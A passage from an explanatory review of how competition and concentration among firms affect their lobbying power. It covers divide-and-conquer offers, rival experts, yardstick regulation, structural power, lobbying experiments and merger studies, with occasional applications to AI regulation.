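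The government then offers one firm a sweetener slightly above 1. Signing now costs that firm slightly less than 4, so it signs regardless of what the others do. Each of the other two expects to lose 6 if both refuse and 12 if it refuses alone, so both sign at a cost of 5. The government gets all three signatures for slightly more than 1 and never imposes the penalty. The firms lose almost 14 in total, compared with 12 if all three had refused.

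*Contracting with Externalities* (Segal 1999) gives a general model of one party making offers to many others whose decisions affect each other. That party wants to leave anyone who refuses worse off, and often the easiest way is to sign up the rest. In the example, a refuser's expected loss rises from 4 to 6 to 12 as the others sign.

How much the government can demand depends on what the firms expect of one another. Segal (1999) concentrates on the outcome preferred by the party making the offers. In this example, that is the outcome in which each firm expects the others to sign, fears the whole penalty, and would accept an agreement costing it almost 12. Segal's *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (2003) examines what happens when that party cannot steer everyone to its preferred outcome, or cannot offer different terms to different people. If the firms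 will refuse together whenever they can, the government has to offer the first firm terms it would accept even if the others refuse, and can then offer the others worse terms.

| What the firms expect, and the terms allowed | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firms refuse together if they can; equal terms | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Firms refuse together if they can; separate terms | 4 | 6 | 12 | 22 |
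| Each firm expects the others to sign | 12 | 12 | 12 | 36 |

These are almost exactly the highest costs the government could impose on the firms through the agreement. If the government has a duty to treat all firms equally, it loses almost half of what it could otherwise get from wary firms. The duty also protects firms from favouritism, which a regulator could easily practise without it.

When firms differ, the order in which a government approaches them matters. Chan (2025), in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, derives the best order for a broad class of these problems. In Chan's application to networks, the first offer goes to the participant with the lowest ratio of how much it cares about others' choices to how much its own choice matters to them. By that logic, a government would start with a firm whose signature affects its rivals a lot but which cares little about theirs.

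Firms can resist signing if they coordinate. Before the government offers the sweetener, they only need to talk, because once all three plan to refuse, none gains by signing. The sweetener makes talk insufficient, because the first firm then does better by signing regardless of what it has promised. But if the firms can make binding contracts, the other two will pay the first to hold out, since the three together lose 15 by signing and only 12 by refusing. The government must then offer more than 3 in total to get them to sign, about three times the original price. A long relationship may serve the same purpose as a contract, because firms can punish a defector later.

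The random draw weakens the government's plan. If the government announced in advance the order in which it would penalise refusers, the first firm would face a certain loss of 12 and would sign. The second firm would then be first in line and would sign too, as would the third, so the government would not need a sweetener.

*Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* (Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang, 2024) reports a test of the divide-and-conquer approach on 13,432 late payers of property taxes in a district of Lima. The city could seize money from only about 400 bank accounts a month. For half of the taxpayers, it followed its usual practice, warning most people and acting later against some. It ranked the other half, gave those at the top a firm deadline, and moved on to the next people as they paid. Over five months, it collected 9.2 percent more from the ranked half, or about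 7.5 percent more after correcting for a few large payments, with almost the same number of seizures (533 against 531).

Only the people at the top of the ranking responded strongly. Those next in line hardly reacted, which suggests that most people don't reason far along the chain. Three companies with lawyers should find the reasoning easier than thousands of householders. The companies could also do things that householders can't, such as contesting the penalty for years or lobbying to shrink the agency's budget.

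Secrecy can also undermine divide-and-conquer offers, which work because the second firm knows what the first was offered. *Private contracting with externalities* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2017) shows that such offers cannot arise in equilibrium if each party sees only its own offer and an unexpected offer doesn't change its beliefs about what the others received. A government that negotiates confidentially with each company may give up this leverage.

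Companies can use the same method on policymakers, many of whom decide by vote. In *Bribing Voters*, Ernesto Dal Bó (2004) imagines a developer who wants to build on land that three neighbours own together. All three would lose from the sale, which needs two votes. She promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus full compensation if that vote is decisive. Voting yes is then better for each neighbour whatever the others do. All three vote yes, so no single vote is decisive, and she gets the land for three pennies. The offers would work even in secret, because no neighbour needs to know what the others were promised.

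A single owner would have demanded full compensation, so giving a decision to a committee may make influence cheaper. Dal Bó examines several defences. If votes are secret, the developer can't reward a decisive vote and must compensate two of the three neighbours in full. Open votes can be better in a legislature, where members who vote against their constituents' wishes risk their seats. With open votes, if each neighbour would lose 5 from the development and another 2 in reputation from voting yes, the developer would have to pay at least 6. Members who can bind one another, as in disciplined political parties, can raise the price much further.

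### Rival experts and comparisons between firms

A government that overestimates what a rule would cost will ask for too little. Disagreement between companies can reveal the true cost.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, 1986) models companies that can withhold facts from officials but cannot lie, because officials can check whatever they submit. An official who knows what evidence a company must have can infer from its silence that the evidence is unfavourable. Companies with favourable results will therefore disclose them. Those with mediocre results then disclose too, because silence would make their results look worse than they are. Eventually only the companies with the worst results stay silent, so the official can infer their results as well.

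An official regulating a new technology may not know what to ask companies for. Milgrom and Roberts found that rivalry between companies can make up for this ignorance if, whenever the official is about to make a mistake, at least one company would gain from correcting it and has the evidence to do so.

Suppose that a safety test usually costs €8 million. Company A opposes a testing rule and submits the €20 million bill from its first attempt. Company B already runs the test routinely and wants A to bear the same cost, so it submits its own bills. The official now knows that the test is affordable. If B also wanted to avoid the rule, it would withhold its bills, and the official would see only A's €20 million bill.

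Opposed interests don't guarantee that officials will get useful evidence. Two companies may disagree about who should pay for testing, yet both prefer that officials not learn how often the tests fail. If officials can't verify claims at all, rivals may just contradict each other. A government can reduce this problem by paying for its own experts.

A regulator needs less cooperation from firms when it compares them with each other. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) proposes this for local monopolies such as hospitals and utilities. If a regulator sets a monopoly's price at that monopoly's own cost, the firm gains nothing by becoming more efficient, because its price falls too. Shleifer proposes that the regulator instead set each firm's price at the average cost of the other firms.

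Suppose a regulator sets each of three firms' prices at the average cost of the other two. If each firm has a cost of 10, all three prices start at 10. If one firm cuts its cost to 8, its own price stays at 10 and it earns 2 on each unit. The other two firms' prices fall to 9, the average of 8 and 10, and they lose money until they catch up. The regulator doesn't need to be told how far costs could fall. The same method could set deadlines for fixing safety faults, basing each company's deadline on how fast its rivals fix theirs.

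The firms can defeat the scheme by agreeing to keep their costs at 10. Shleifer recognised this danger. He also recognised that the regulator must be willing to let a firm that falls behind go bankrupt, since firms that expect a rescue have no reason to improve. The firms must also be similar, or the regulator must be able to adjust for their differences. A company that serves its models from its own data centres and one that publishes the weights could each reasonably object to being compared with the other.

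Industry concentration makes it harder for a regulator to compare firms. A merger that reduces three firms to two leaves only one other firm to compare each with, and it makes collusion easier. UK law requires the competition authority to consider whether a merger between water companies in England and Wales would harm the water regulator's ability to compare firms. This is one of the few areas where the law considers how a merger could weaken a regulator's bargaining position.

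### The structural power of business

In all these models, firms deliberately try to influence the policymaker. The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought that most business power needed no such effort. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), he argued that governments in market economies depend on companies for jobs and investment, which officials can encourage but can't command. Politicians who want to be re-elected therefore look after business interests without being asked.

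Lindblom's *The Market as Prison* (1982) argues that if a new rule makes investment less profitable, companies invest less, and the resulting unemployment punishes the government. No company has to make a threat, and the managers may not even be thinking about politics. Political scientists call this structural power, in contrast to the instrumental power that comes from lobbying and donations.

Governments may not get better terms when firms are divided, because firms also have structural power, which comes from governments' dependence on private investment. Free riding can defeat a joint campaign, but firms can each cut investment without coordinating. Competition still helps the government if a rule burdens only one company, since rivals can take over its customers and hire its staff. If the rule lowers profits throughout the industry, no rival has a reason to fill the gap.

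Governments always need investment, yet they do pass rules that companies hate, and business does much better in some decades than in others. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), by the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, offers a partial explanation based on disputes over corporate takeover rules in several European countries and Japan. Managers usually got what they wanted while the subject seemed technical and voters ignored it, but their greater expertise helped them much less once the public was paying attention.

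Public attention raises the minimum terms that a politician can politically accept, but it can also favour the company. Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen argued in *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (2020) that large platform companies draw power from consumers who rely on their services and would resent losing them. An AI company with hundreds of millions of users might benefit in the same way, at least until those users became more worried about the product than attached to it.

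Officials have to judge how much investment a rule would drive away, and they rely mainly on the companies for that information. A company can exaggerate, and officials may believe it because the consequences of being wrong are so serious. Its structural power therefore depends partly on what officials believe. A government that has called a bluff once may have more leverage the next time, even if the economy hasn't changed.

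### Rivalry between governments

Investment that leaves one country usually goes to another, so governments compete to attract it. Suppose an investment worth 10 goes to whichever of two countries has the laxer rules, and they share it equally if their rules are the same. Strict rules are worth 4 to each country in safety. The table lists country 1's payoff first.

| | Country 2 strict | Country 2 lax |
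| --- | --- | --- |
| Country 1 strict | 9, 9 | 4, 10 |
| Country 1 lax | 10, 4 | 5, 5 |

Each country gains 1 by being lax, whatever the other does. Both therefore choose lax rules and end up with 5, although each would have 9 if both had stayed strict. The company gets lax rules in both countries without lobbying either government, and it would get them even if it had many competitors.

If safety were worth more than 5 to each country, both would stay strict. The table also applies only when the investment can go to just one place, which is true of a data centre but not of software. A company that sells software in both countries may apply the stricter rules everywhere to avoid maintaining two versions. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the Brussels effect in 2012, after the many EU rules that companies follow worldwide. Governments with large markets therefore have more leverage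 over sales than over the location of investment.

The argument that strict rules would give another country the technological lead differs from an exit threat. An American AI developer could hardly move to China, so its outside option may be poor. But it can still tell Washington that strict conditions would slow it down while Chinese developers catch up. If officials believe this, they will expect strict conditions to harm the government's own interests and will ask for less, no matter how badly the company needs a deal.

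The argument holds only if the rule slows domestic developers meaningfully, which a few weeks of testing may not do. The rule must also leave their foreign competitors unrestricted. A limit on domestic training does this, but a condition on domestic sales can bind foreign companies too. Finally, the lead must be worth more than the protection the government gives up. That may be true of a military technology that gives the first country a lasting advantage, but much less so of a product that others can copy within months.

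All domestic developers benefit from this argument, even those that otherwise disagree, so rival experts have little reason to challenge it. Officials need evidence from people without a stake in the answer, such as their own technical staff or researchers who study the foreign companies.

Officials in the other country are likely to hear the same argument from their own developers. Each government may then relax its rules because it expects the other to do so, and each can cite the other's decision as proof that it was right. The table suggests that both governments can avoid this outcome if they can commit to strict rules and check that the other complies. Without such checks, a promise to stay strict is no more credible than a firm's promise to refuse a sweetener.

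## Laboratory and field experiments on influence

Donors tend to support politicians who already agree with them, so a donor who gets a meeting might have got it without donating. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly choosing which officials hear from a lobbyist, or what the lobbyist tells them. In the laboratory they can also set the value of every outcome, which lets them test the formal models directly. Potters et al. (1998) recommended laboratory work on lobbying contests partly because direct evidence is hard to obtain.

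### Donors and access to Congress

For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) worked with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group seeking cosponsors for a bill to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group emailed the offices of 191 House members, all from one party, who had not yet cosponsored the bill. Each email asked for a half-hour meeting with about a dozen local CREDO members, all of whom had given money to political campaigns. The emails described the attendees as "local campaign donors" to 64 randomly chosen offices and as constituents to the other 127.

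| Who met the group | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone from the office | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The word "donors" mostly changed whom an office sent and had little effect on whether it agreed to meet. If the word made no difference, a gap as large as the one for senior staff would arise less than 1 percent of the time. The evidence for members of Congress themselves is weaker, since a gap that large would arise about 7 percent of the time. The size of the effect is uncertain because few senior people came to the meetings. They came in 12 of the 64 "donor" offices and 7 of the other 127. If four of those 12 offices had sent a junior aide instead, donors would have met senior people at a little over twice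 the constituents' rate, rather than more than three times.

The email did not say that the donors had given to the member they wanted to meet. An office might have hoped for a future donation, or assumed that donors know more about policy or care more about the bill. Kalla and Broockman could not separate these explanations.

The experiment did not involve competing firms, so it doesn't test any of the four claims about competition. It does support the assumption behind the two claims about lobbying that political money gets the giver something worth having. It also shows another reason spending records can be misleading, since a gift to one politician may give the donor access to the offices of others.

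### Lobbying state legislators

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports much less encouraging results for lobbyists from four experiments in two US state legislatures. In each experiment, a lobbyist gave legislators research on pending bills or budget items. The researchers then counted how many legislators publicly supported the proposals, by cosponsoring them in the first experiment and by posting on Twitter in the other three.

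| Date | Lobbyist and type of contact | Legislators | Support without briefing | Support with briefing | Adjusted effect in points (standard error) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2016 | Citizen advocate, in person | 81 | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (2.1) |
| May 2016 | College's own lobbyist, email | 210 | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (1.4) |
| January 2017 | Same lobbyist, email and post | 206 | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (1.7) |
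| March 2018 | Trade association president, email | 196 | 0% | 0% | 0.0 (0.0) |

The true effect probably lies within two standard errors of each estimate. The first three experiments therefore do not rule out a gain of between one and three percentage points, but they make a large gain unlikely. The fourth provides very little evidence because no legislator in either group posted the message. In the second and third experiments, the lobbyist asked every legislator to post but sent the research only to some, so those experiments tested the effect of the research, not of the request.

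The first experiment also compared the advocate, a disabled veteran, with a member of the legislature's own staff who gave the same information about bills to help veterans. Legislators cosponsored 26.7 percent of the bills on which the staffer was due to brief them, about ten points more than without a briefing. By chance, the staffer's briefings included two already popular bills unusually often. Adjusting for this cuts the estimate to 4.0 points with a standard error of 3.1, which is compatible with no effect.

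Camp and colleagues nonetheless conclude that legislators trust staff more than lobbyists. Their best evidence is an earlier experiment by Zelizer with the same staffer, in which similar briefings raised cosponsorship by about five points. If they are right, a government that employs its own experts gets advice its politicians will use, as well as a check on what companies tell it.

The college experiments concerned shared-interest rules, since student aid and building grants would help many colleges at once. They suggest that a cheap mass email to legislators may be worth little to an industry, no matter how few firms share the benefit. They do not test whether competition lowers lobbying for shared-interest rules, because the number of colleges stayed the same.

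### Lobbying over dinner

*Social Lobbying* (Grose, Lopez and colleagues, 2022) found that changing where the lobbyist and the official met had a large effect. A lobbying firm randomly assigned all members of California's legislature to three groups. It asked one group to meet in their offices and another to meet in a restaurant, and left the third alone. In both settings, the lobbyist asked the legislator or an aide to support a policy publicly on social media.

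Good Authority's *When lobbyists and legislators socialize, lobbyists are more likely to get what they want* reports that support was more than 25 percentage points higher in the restaurant group than in either other group. Camp and colleagues give a figure of 12 points for the same experiment. The two figures could be consistent if the larger one counts only legislators who accepted the invitation. Even the smaller effect is several times the largest effect that Camp and colleagues' results would allow for an emailed briefing.

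The office meetings apparently achieved little, which fits the results from the other two states. Meeting at a restaurant worked best with legislators whose earlier positions were close to the interest group's, so the meal may have turned quiet sympathy into public support more often than it changed minds. A relaxed, uninterrupted conversation could explain the restaurant's effect as well as a sense of obligation could.

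Of 316 lobbyists in ten states who answered the researchers' survey, 90 percent had lobbied lawmakers in a bar, restaurant or similar place. Dinner costs very little compared with a large company's lobbying budget, so if the California result holds elsewhere, a firm's total spending could be a poor guide even to the influence it gains through lobbying.

### Why a meeting is easier to get than a vote

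A politician gives up much less by granting a meeting than by changing a vote. Suppose she values the hope of a future donation at 5, half an hour of her chief of staff's time at 1, and not having to vote against her party and constituents at 40. She will grant the meeting but refuse to change her vote. Even a small chance of a donation is enough to get the meeting, but the donation would have to be at least eight times as valuable to change her vote.

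A vote is also public, and many people try to influence it. Camp and colleagues point out that lobbyists, party leaders, journalists and constituents cannot all have large, independent effects on the same decision, so legislators must ignore most appeals most of the time. They may respond to some kinds of lobbying and ignore others. In a 2020 experiment by Alan Yan, which Camp and colleagues describe, phone calls from an interest group's staff did not make state legislators more likely to support its bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did.

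Still, neither experiment tested whether money that secured a meeting also changed a vote. Congress never voted on the bill in Kalla and Broockman's experiment. Only nine members cosponsored it during the study, the same share in both groups, and several of their offices had never replied to the meeting request. Camp and colleagues studied information, not donations, and measured public support instead of votes. The two experiments are consistent with the claim that money buys access but not votes, but they do not establish it.

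Access could also affect policy before any vote. Changing a definition in a draft or adding a narrow exemption is less politically risky than reversing a public position, because few people notice. Camp and colleagues' lobbyists made contact after most of the text was settled, so their results provide little evidence about this kind of influence. Yet this kind probably matters most for technical rules, where the wording determines which products a law covers.

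### Menu auctions with real bidders

Menu-auction models usually assume that firms make "truthful" offers, meaning that a firm's offers for two policies differ by as much as the policies differ in value to the firm. Kirchsteiger and Prat (2001), in *Inefficient equilibria in lobbying*, tested this assumption against a simpler pattern in which each bidder offers money for only one policy. They designed a laboratory game in which the two patterns led to different policies. Participants reached the policy predicted by the simpler pattern in 65 percent of matches and the one predicted by truthful offers in less than 5 percent.

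An invented example shows why this matters for a government's bargaining power. Companies A and B each value their own favourite rule at 10, a compromise at 8 and the other's favourite at 0. The ministry does not care which rule it adopts. With truthful offers, each company bids 4 for its favourite and 2 for the compromise. The ministry gets 4 whatever it chooses, and the theory predicts the compromise, which is worth 16 to the companies together.

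If each company bids only for its favourite rule, both bid 10. The ministry takes one company's money and adopts a rule worth just 10 in total. Neither company can secure the compromise alone, because it would have to pay 10 for a rule it values at 8.

In this example, the ministry receives 10 from the worse outcome, compared with 4 from the better one. The experiment therefore does not undermine the claim that divided firms give policymakers better terms, but it casts doubt on the theory's prediction about which policy they will choose.

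Kirchsteiger and Prat's explanation is that a full menu takes far more calculation. A bill with ten yes-or-no provisions has 1,024 possible versions, and even a company with a large policy department is unlikely to price them all. Firms that want the same protection might face this difficulty too if they bid for different versions of it. A monopoly would not, so simpler bidding could strengthen the claim that competition lowers lobbying for rules that firms have a shared interest in.

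Laboratory contests over divisive rules can be more wasteful than Tullock's simple formula predicts. Under that formula, two equal rivals together spend half the value of the prize. Bullock and Rutström studied a game in which the players' efforts also determined how much money would pass from one side to the other. Their theory predicted that the players could together spend more than the transfer was worth, and participants did so whether or not the sides had equal political power. This supports the idea that divisive rules provoke heavy spending, but it doesn't show that an additional competitor would increase that spending.

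### Separate offers and targets who can talk

The best laboratory evidence on divide-and-conquer offers comes from research on exclusive contracts. A seller who fears a new competitor pays buyers to promise not to buy from that competitor. If enough buyers sign, the competitor stays out of the market and all the buyers face higher prices. A government seeking companies' signatures on a safety agreement is in much the same position as this seller.

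Suppose there are two buyers, one signature is enough to keep the competitor out, and each buyer would save 10 if the competitor entered. The seller offers each of them 3. A buyer who expects the other to refuse will also refuse, to save 10, but one who expects the other to sign might as well take the 3. Talking to each other should help both refuse. But the seller could instead offer one buyer 11, which is worth accepting whatever the other does, and the other buyer's refusal would then achieve nothing.

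In the experiment reported in *Naked Exclusion*, Landeo and Spier (2009) found that when the seller had to make equal offers, letting the buyers communicate reduced exclusion and led sellers to offer more. When the seller could make separate offers to buyers who could communicate, exclusion became more likely, and sellers turned to divide-and-conquer offers. The buyers' promises to each other were not binding, much like those made in informal talks between companies.

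Two further results matter for governments. Exclusion was more common when the seller chose the payments than when the experimenters fixed them. A follow-up, *Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure* (Landeo and Spier, 2012), added a fourth player as the possible competitor and found that buyers coordinated better when they could communicate with that player. A trade association that wanted companies to reject an agreement might similarly help them coordinate.

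In theory, a seller who approaches buyers one after another can exclude the competitor at almost no cost, because each buyer sees that refusing alone would be useless. In *Naked exclusion in the lab*, Boone, Müller and Suetens found that sellers who made offers in sequence did exclude more often than those who made them all at once. But the sequential sellers had to pay substantial amounts, since buyers accepted more readily when the payment was higher. Like most of the Lima taxpayers, the buyers apparently did not follow the reasoning to its end. A government using such offers should expect to pay more than the theoretical minimum.

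The evidence on secrecy is mixed. In an earlier version of their study, Landeo and Spier (2008) found that secret offers weakened the seller, which fits the theory that divide-and-conquer offers depend on targets knowing what others received. Boone and colleagues, however, found that being free to make separate offers increased exclusion only when sellers could make them both secretly and in sequence. Secrecy may therefore help or hurt the seller depending on the order of the offers, and neither result justifies a general rule for governments.

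All these experiments support the claim that divided firms give policymakers better terms, though separate offers can divide firms even when their interests are the same. They also suggest that a ban on unequal treatment would hurt a government most when the firms talk to each other regularly.

### Rival advisers who exaggerate

Opposed advisers may be less useful than the theory of competing experts implies. Minozzi and Woon (2016) had two people send messages to a third, who had to decide without knowing exactly what either sender wanted. At first the messages conveyed more than standard theory predicts, although both senders exaggerated. They exaggerated more over repeated rounds, until communication broke down.

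Suppose a safety test costs €8 million. A company that opposes a rule requiring the test claims it costs €20 million, and a rival that wants the rule claims €4 million. An official who splits the difference estimates €12 million. She could correct for the exaggeration if she knew how strongly each company felt about the rule, but companies have good reason to hide that.

The more hopeful argument by Milgrom and Roberts applies to companies that can withhold evidence but can't lie. The experiment therefore weakens their argument when companies submit forecasts and estimates, but not when they submit invoices and test results that officials can check. Whether policymakers get better terms may depend as much on their power to verify evidence as on divisions among firms.

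The setting affects how much people exaggerate. *Lying Aversion, Lobbying, and Context in a Strategic Communication Experiment* (Minozzi and Woon, 2012) compared participants who played the same game with instructions in either political or abstract language. In the early rounds, those who read the political version exaggerated more in line with their own interests. *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2024) raised the possibility that most such experiments artificially encourage exaggeration by restricting messages, often to just a number. Real lobbyists, by contrast, have to give reasons, which an official can question.

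### From one contact to a whole industry

Laboratory participants usually play for modest sums and leave after an hour or two. Companies have more at stake, more time to think and staff who work on these decisions full time, so they might behave more as the theory predicts. They could also be better at colluding or hiding evidence.

The field experiments used real lobbyists and real bills, but they measured the effect of adding one contact to existing relationships. The lobbyists who worked with Camp and colleagues already knew the legislature well. Even sending the research in two successive years did not increase support. Only 1.2 percent of legislators who received it twice supported the proposal, compared with 2.4 percent of those who never received it. This result still provides little evidence about how years of acquaintance influence legislators.

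Some of these experiments also excluded the most powerful legislators. In the 2016 college experiment, the lobbyist had to contact a few party leaders, so the researchers left them out of the random draw. They also left out leaders and important committee members in 2018. If lobbying works mainly through such people, experiments on the rest of the legislature will underestimate its effect.

None of these experiments varied the number of firms in a real industry. Laboratory researchers can change some features of competition. In *Manufacturers' Dilemma Falling into Exclusive-Offer Competition*, Kitamura, Matsushima and colleagues (2025) varied bargaining power and how similar two manufacturers' products were when both wanted an exclusive deal with the same buyer. But researchers cannot assign real companies to merge or stay separate, so economists studying how concentration affects lobbying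 have to rely on real mergers, which companies choose for reasons that may also affect how much they lobby.

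## Statistical studies of mergers and concentration across industries

Disclosure records show what merging companies spent on lobbying before and after they merged, but these companies differ from those that don't merge. In the data that Cowgill and colleagues assembled, firms that merged with another firm in the sample spent an average of $334,000 on lobbying per half-year, while firms that never did spent an average of $21,000. Large companies merge more and lobby more, so comparing the two groups reveals little about how merging affects lobbying.

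### Firms before and after a merger

Cowgill and colleagues therefore compared firms with their own past. They matched about 15,000 companies, mostly listed in the United States, with federal lobbying reports and PAC contributions from 1999 to 2017. They treated companies that later merged as a single group from the start.

Measuring how a merger changes lobbying spending requires comparing the merged company's spending with the two companies' combined spending before the merger. For example, if company A spends $100,000 and company B spends $50,000, and the merged company spends $220,000, the increase is $70,000. Comparing the merged company with A alone would give an increase of $120,000, because it would count B's old $50,000 budget as new spending.

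The 15,000 companies formed about 12,000 groups, most of them a single company that never merged. Cowgill and colleagues related each group's total lobbying to the number of companies in it that were still separate. This event study removes permanent differences between groups and changes that affected all of them in the same half-year, and it adjusts for revenue. A fuller version also adjusts for industry trends and for each firm's spending habits over the four-year election cycle. The result could still be misleading if something else happened to a company around the time of its merger.

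Their other design tries to reduce that risk by using merger waves. Mergers tend to come in bursts that affect some industries more than others. Suppose a group earns 80 percent of its revenue in banking and 20 percent in insurance, and there have been 50 mergers in banking so far and 10 in insurance. Its exposure to merger waves is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 42. Cowgill and colleagues used this exposure to predict when each group would merge, and estimated the effect of mergers on lobbying using only those predictions.

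The table gives the estimated effect of one merger in the versions with full controls, with standard errors in brackets.

| Outcome | Event study | Merger-wave design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lobbying per half-year | $69,000 (28,000) | $179,000 (55,000) |
| PAC contributions per half-year | $3,900 (2,500) | $9,400 (5,000) |
| Chance of a first in-house lobbying team, in points | 1.5 (0.4) | 7.3 (2.3) |
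| Chance of a first outside lobbyist, in points | 0.7 (0.4) | 6.6 (4.0) |
| Chance of a first PAC, in points | 1.7 (0.4) | 4.6 (2.9) |

Across both designs, Cowgill and colleagues estimate the increase in lobbying at $70,000 to $180,000 per half-year, or about 15 to 35 percent of what merging firms spent on average. They describe the same amounts as annual in a short summary of the study, but the full paper's tables are for half-years. The merger-wave estimates are probably higher because large companies' mergers follow the waves more closely.

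According to the paper's introduction, a merger makes a firm 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points more likely to form its first in-house lobbying team. That range fits the event study, but the merger-wave estimate is about 7 points. Even 1.5 points is noticeable when only 8 percent of firms lobbied at all at the start of the period. The evidence that mergers lead firms to hire a first outside lobbyist is weaker, which makes sense if the fixed cost of an in-house office keeps many firms from lobbying.

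Campaign contributions also seem to rise, but none of the four main estimates of the amount is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The event study clearly shows that merging firms were more likely to set up their first PAC.

The differences between mergers fit the idea that a merger increases lobbying by ending a rivalry. In the event study, lobbying spending rose by about $83,000 per merger when all the companies in a group belonged to one industry. The increase was about $8,000 smaller for each additional industry in the group. Among firms with below-median revenue, the increase was only $16,000 and could easily have been due to chance.

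Cowgill and colleagues also totaled lobbying within each of about 60 industries to check whether other firms cut back when the merging firms spent more. Each merger was associated with an increase of $154,000 to $209,000 in lobbying by the industry's trade associations. The associated increase for the industry as a whole was a statistically insignificant $100,000 without the additional controls and a statistically significant $223,000 with them.

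These averages are in dollars, so a few very large spenders can strongly affect them. Cowgill and colleagues repeated the analysis using logarithms, which measure proportional changes and limit the influence of the largest budgets. The event study still shows an increase, of roughly 10 percent, but the merger-wave and industry results are no longer statistically significant. Logarithms suit these data badly, since most firms spend nothing and zero has no logarithm. Still, the evidence that merging firms increase their spending is stronger than the evidence on how large the increase is or whether it spreads to the rest of the industry. The research organisation Equitable Growth reached a similar view in *New research suggests connections between market concentration and the exercise of political power in the United States*, warning that the results are not robust enough for antitrust enforcers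 to quantify the link.

### Regulatory threats as a rival explanation

The prospect of new regulation might lead an industry both to consolidate and to lobby more. If a privacy law is expected, for example, small companies may sell themselves to larger ones that can afford to comply, while companies of all sizes hire lobbyists to weaken the bill. Mergers and lobbying would then rise together even if neither caused the other.

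The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that opposes aggressive antitrust policy, raised a similar objection in *Oops! It Turns Out Aggressive Antitrust Would Increase Business Lobbying* (2023). It was responding to a 2021 study by Reed Showalter for the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against monopoly. Showalter found that lobbying rose with concentration among internet companies, drug makers and oil and gas producers. ITIF pointed out that all three industries were also facing more regulatory scrutiny. It also criticised his choice of time lag, because the relationship was far from significant with a lag of three years and highly significant with four.

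The objection applies less strongly to the merger study, which covers far more industries and has better controls. In one check, Cowgill and colleagues compared firms only with others in the same industry and the same half-year. A threat that hit the whole industry equally could not have produced the result. The estimated increase barely changed, at about $68,000 in the event study and $144,000 to $175,000 in the merger-wave design. A threat aimed at a single company, such as an investigation of a dominant platform, could still explain the increase.

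They also tested whether merging companies faced more political trouble, using a measure by Tarek Hassan and colleagues (2019) of the share of a company's investor calls that concerns political risk. After a merger, this measure rose by 0.004 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.008, which makes a large increase unlikely. Of eight kinds of political risk, only trade policy showed a statistically significant rise, and it was small.

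That evidence covers only the firms that hold regular calls, about a third of the total, and the rise in lobbying among them is uncertain ($40,000, with a standard error of $27,000). The check was also designed to address the concern that a merger attracts hostile attention afterwards, whereas in ITIF's version the threat comes first. In that case lobbying would probably start rising before the merger, but Cowgill and colleagues found little sign of this in the preceding six months.

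Regulatory threats may also do little to raise an industry's total lobbying. McCarty and Shahshahani (2023), in *Testing Political Antitrust*, examined nearly a million federal lobbying records from 1999 to 2017. The financial sector's share of all lobbying fell in 2008 and 2009, during the financial crisis, and rose only slightly in 2010, when Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act to regulate it. Lobbying on banking and finance did jump in those years, but mainly because organisations moved money from other issues. The same happened in health care when Congress debated the Affordable Care Act.

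Unlike the merger study, ITIF found that lobbying spending fell after mergers. In 25 of the largest mergers between 2000 and 2019, the merged company spent an average of $1.6 million less on lobbying two years after the merger than the separate companies had spent in total the year before it. As a share of revenue, lobbying spending fell by 19 percent. In 15 corporate spin-offs, it rose by an average of $57,000.

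ITIF acknowledges that these results are not causal. It had no comparison group of similar companies that stayed separate, and with only 25 deals, one or two large budgets could dominate the average. The starting year is also a poor baseline for very large mergers, because companies may be lobbying that year for permission to merge. This problem should matter less in the broader study, where most mergers attracted no close antitrust review. But ITIF's figures are a useful warning that an average increase across thousands of firms may not apply to the very largest deals.

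### Mergers within and across state borders

*Consolidation and Political Influence in the Auto Retail Industry* (Moshary and Slattery, 2024) studies an industry in which the political benefits of a merger depend on geography. US states set most of the rules that matter to car dealers, including sales taxes and the franchise laws that protect existing dealers from new ones. Most buyers shop close to home, but some local markets cross a state border.

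A car dealer whose market crosses a state border gains less from lobbying its own state, because if that state cuts its sales tax on cars, customers from the other side still pay their home state's tax. A merger near the border may therefore reduce competition for customers as much as one in the interior, but it does less to combine the benefits of lobbying a single state government.

Moshary and Slattery collected lobbying records from 27 states and identified the largest dealership acquisitions in each. The average acquisition involved only 7.5 dealerships, and statewide concentration typically rose from 66 to 80 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which runs to 10,000. Antitrust authorities would not normally worry about figures this low, so dealers had little reason to lobby for approval of the mergers themselves.

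Moshary and Slattery nevertheless report that dealers' lobbying spending rose by 55 to 70 percent, or $135,000 to $175,000 a year in the average state. The true increase may be larger, because their main estimate is 0.71 on a logarithmic scale, which converts to a doubling of spending. However, the estimate has a standard error of 0.29, so it is compatible with anything from a 15 percent rise to more than a tripling.

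The estimated effect was much smaller for mergers in border markets than for those in interior markets, but the difference could be due to chance. A comparison between states gives stronger evidence. Lobbying rose more in states such as Texas, where local car markets lie almost entirely inside the state, than in states such as New York, where many people live near a border, and this difference is statistically significant.

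Moshary and Slattery also checked whether dealer groups lobby more everywhere as they grow. When the same buyers made their largest acquisitions in other states, their lobbying in the original state did not increase significantly. The estimate was still positive, at 0.42 compared with 1.01 for in-state mergers, and both are imprecise, so company growth could explain part of the effect.

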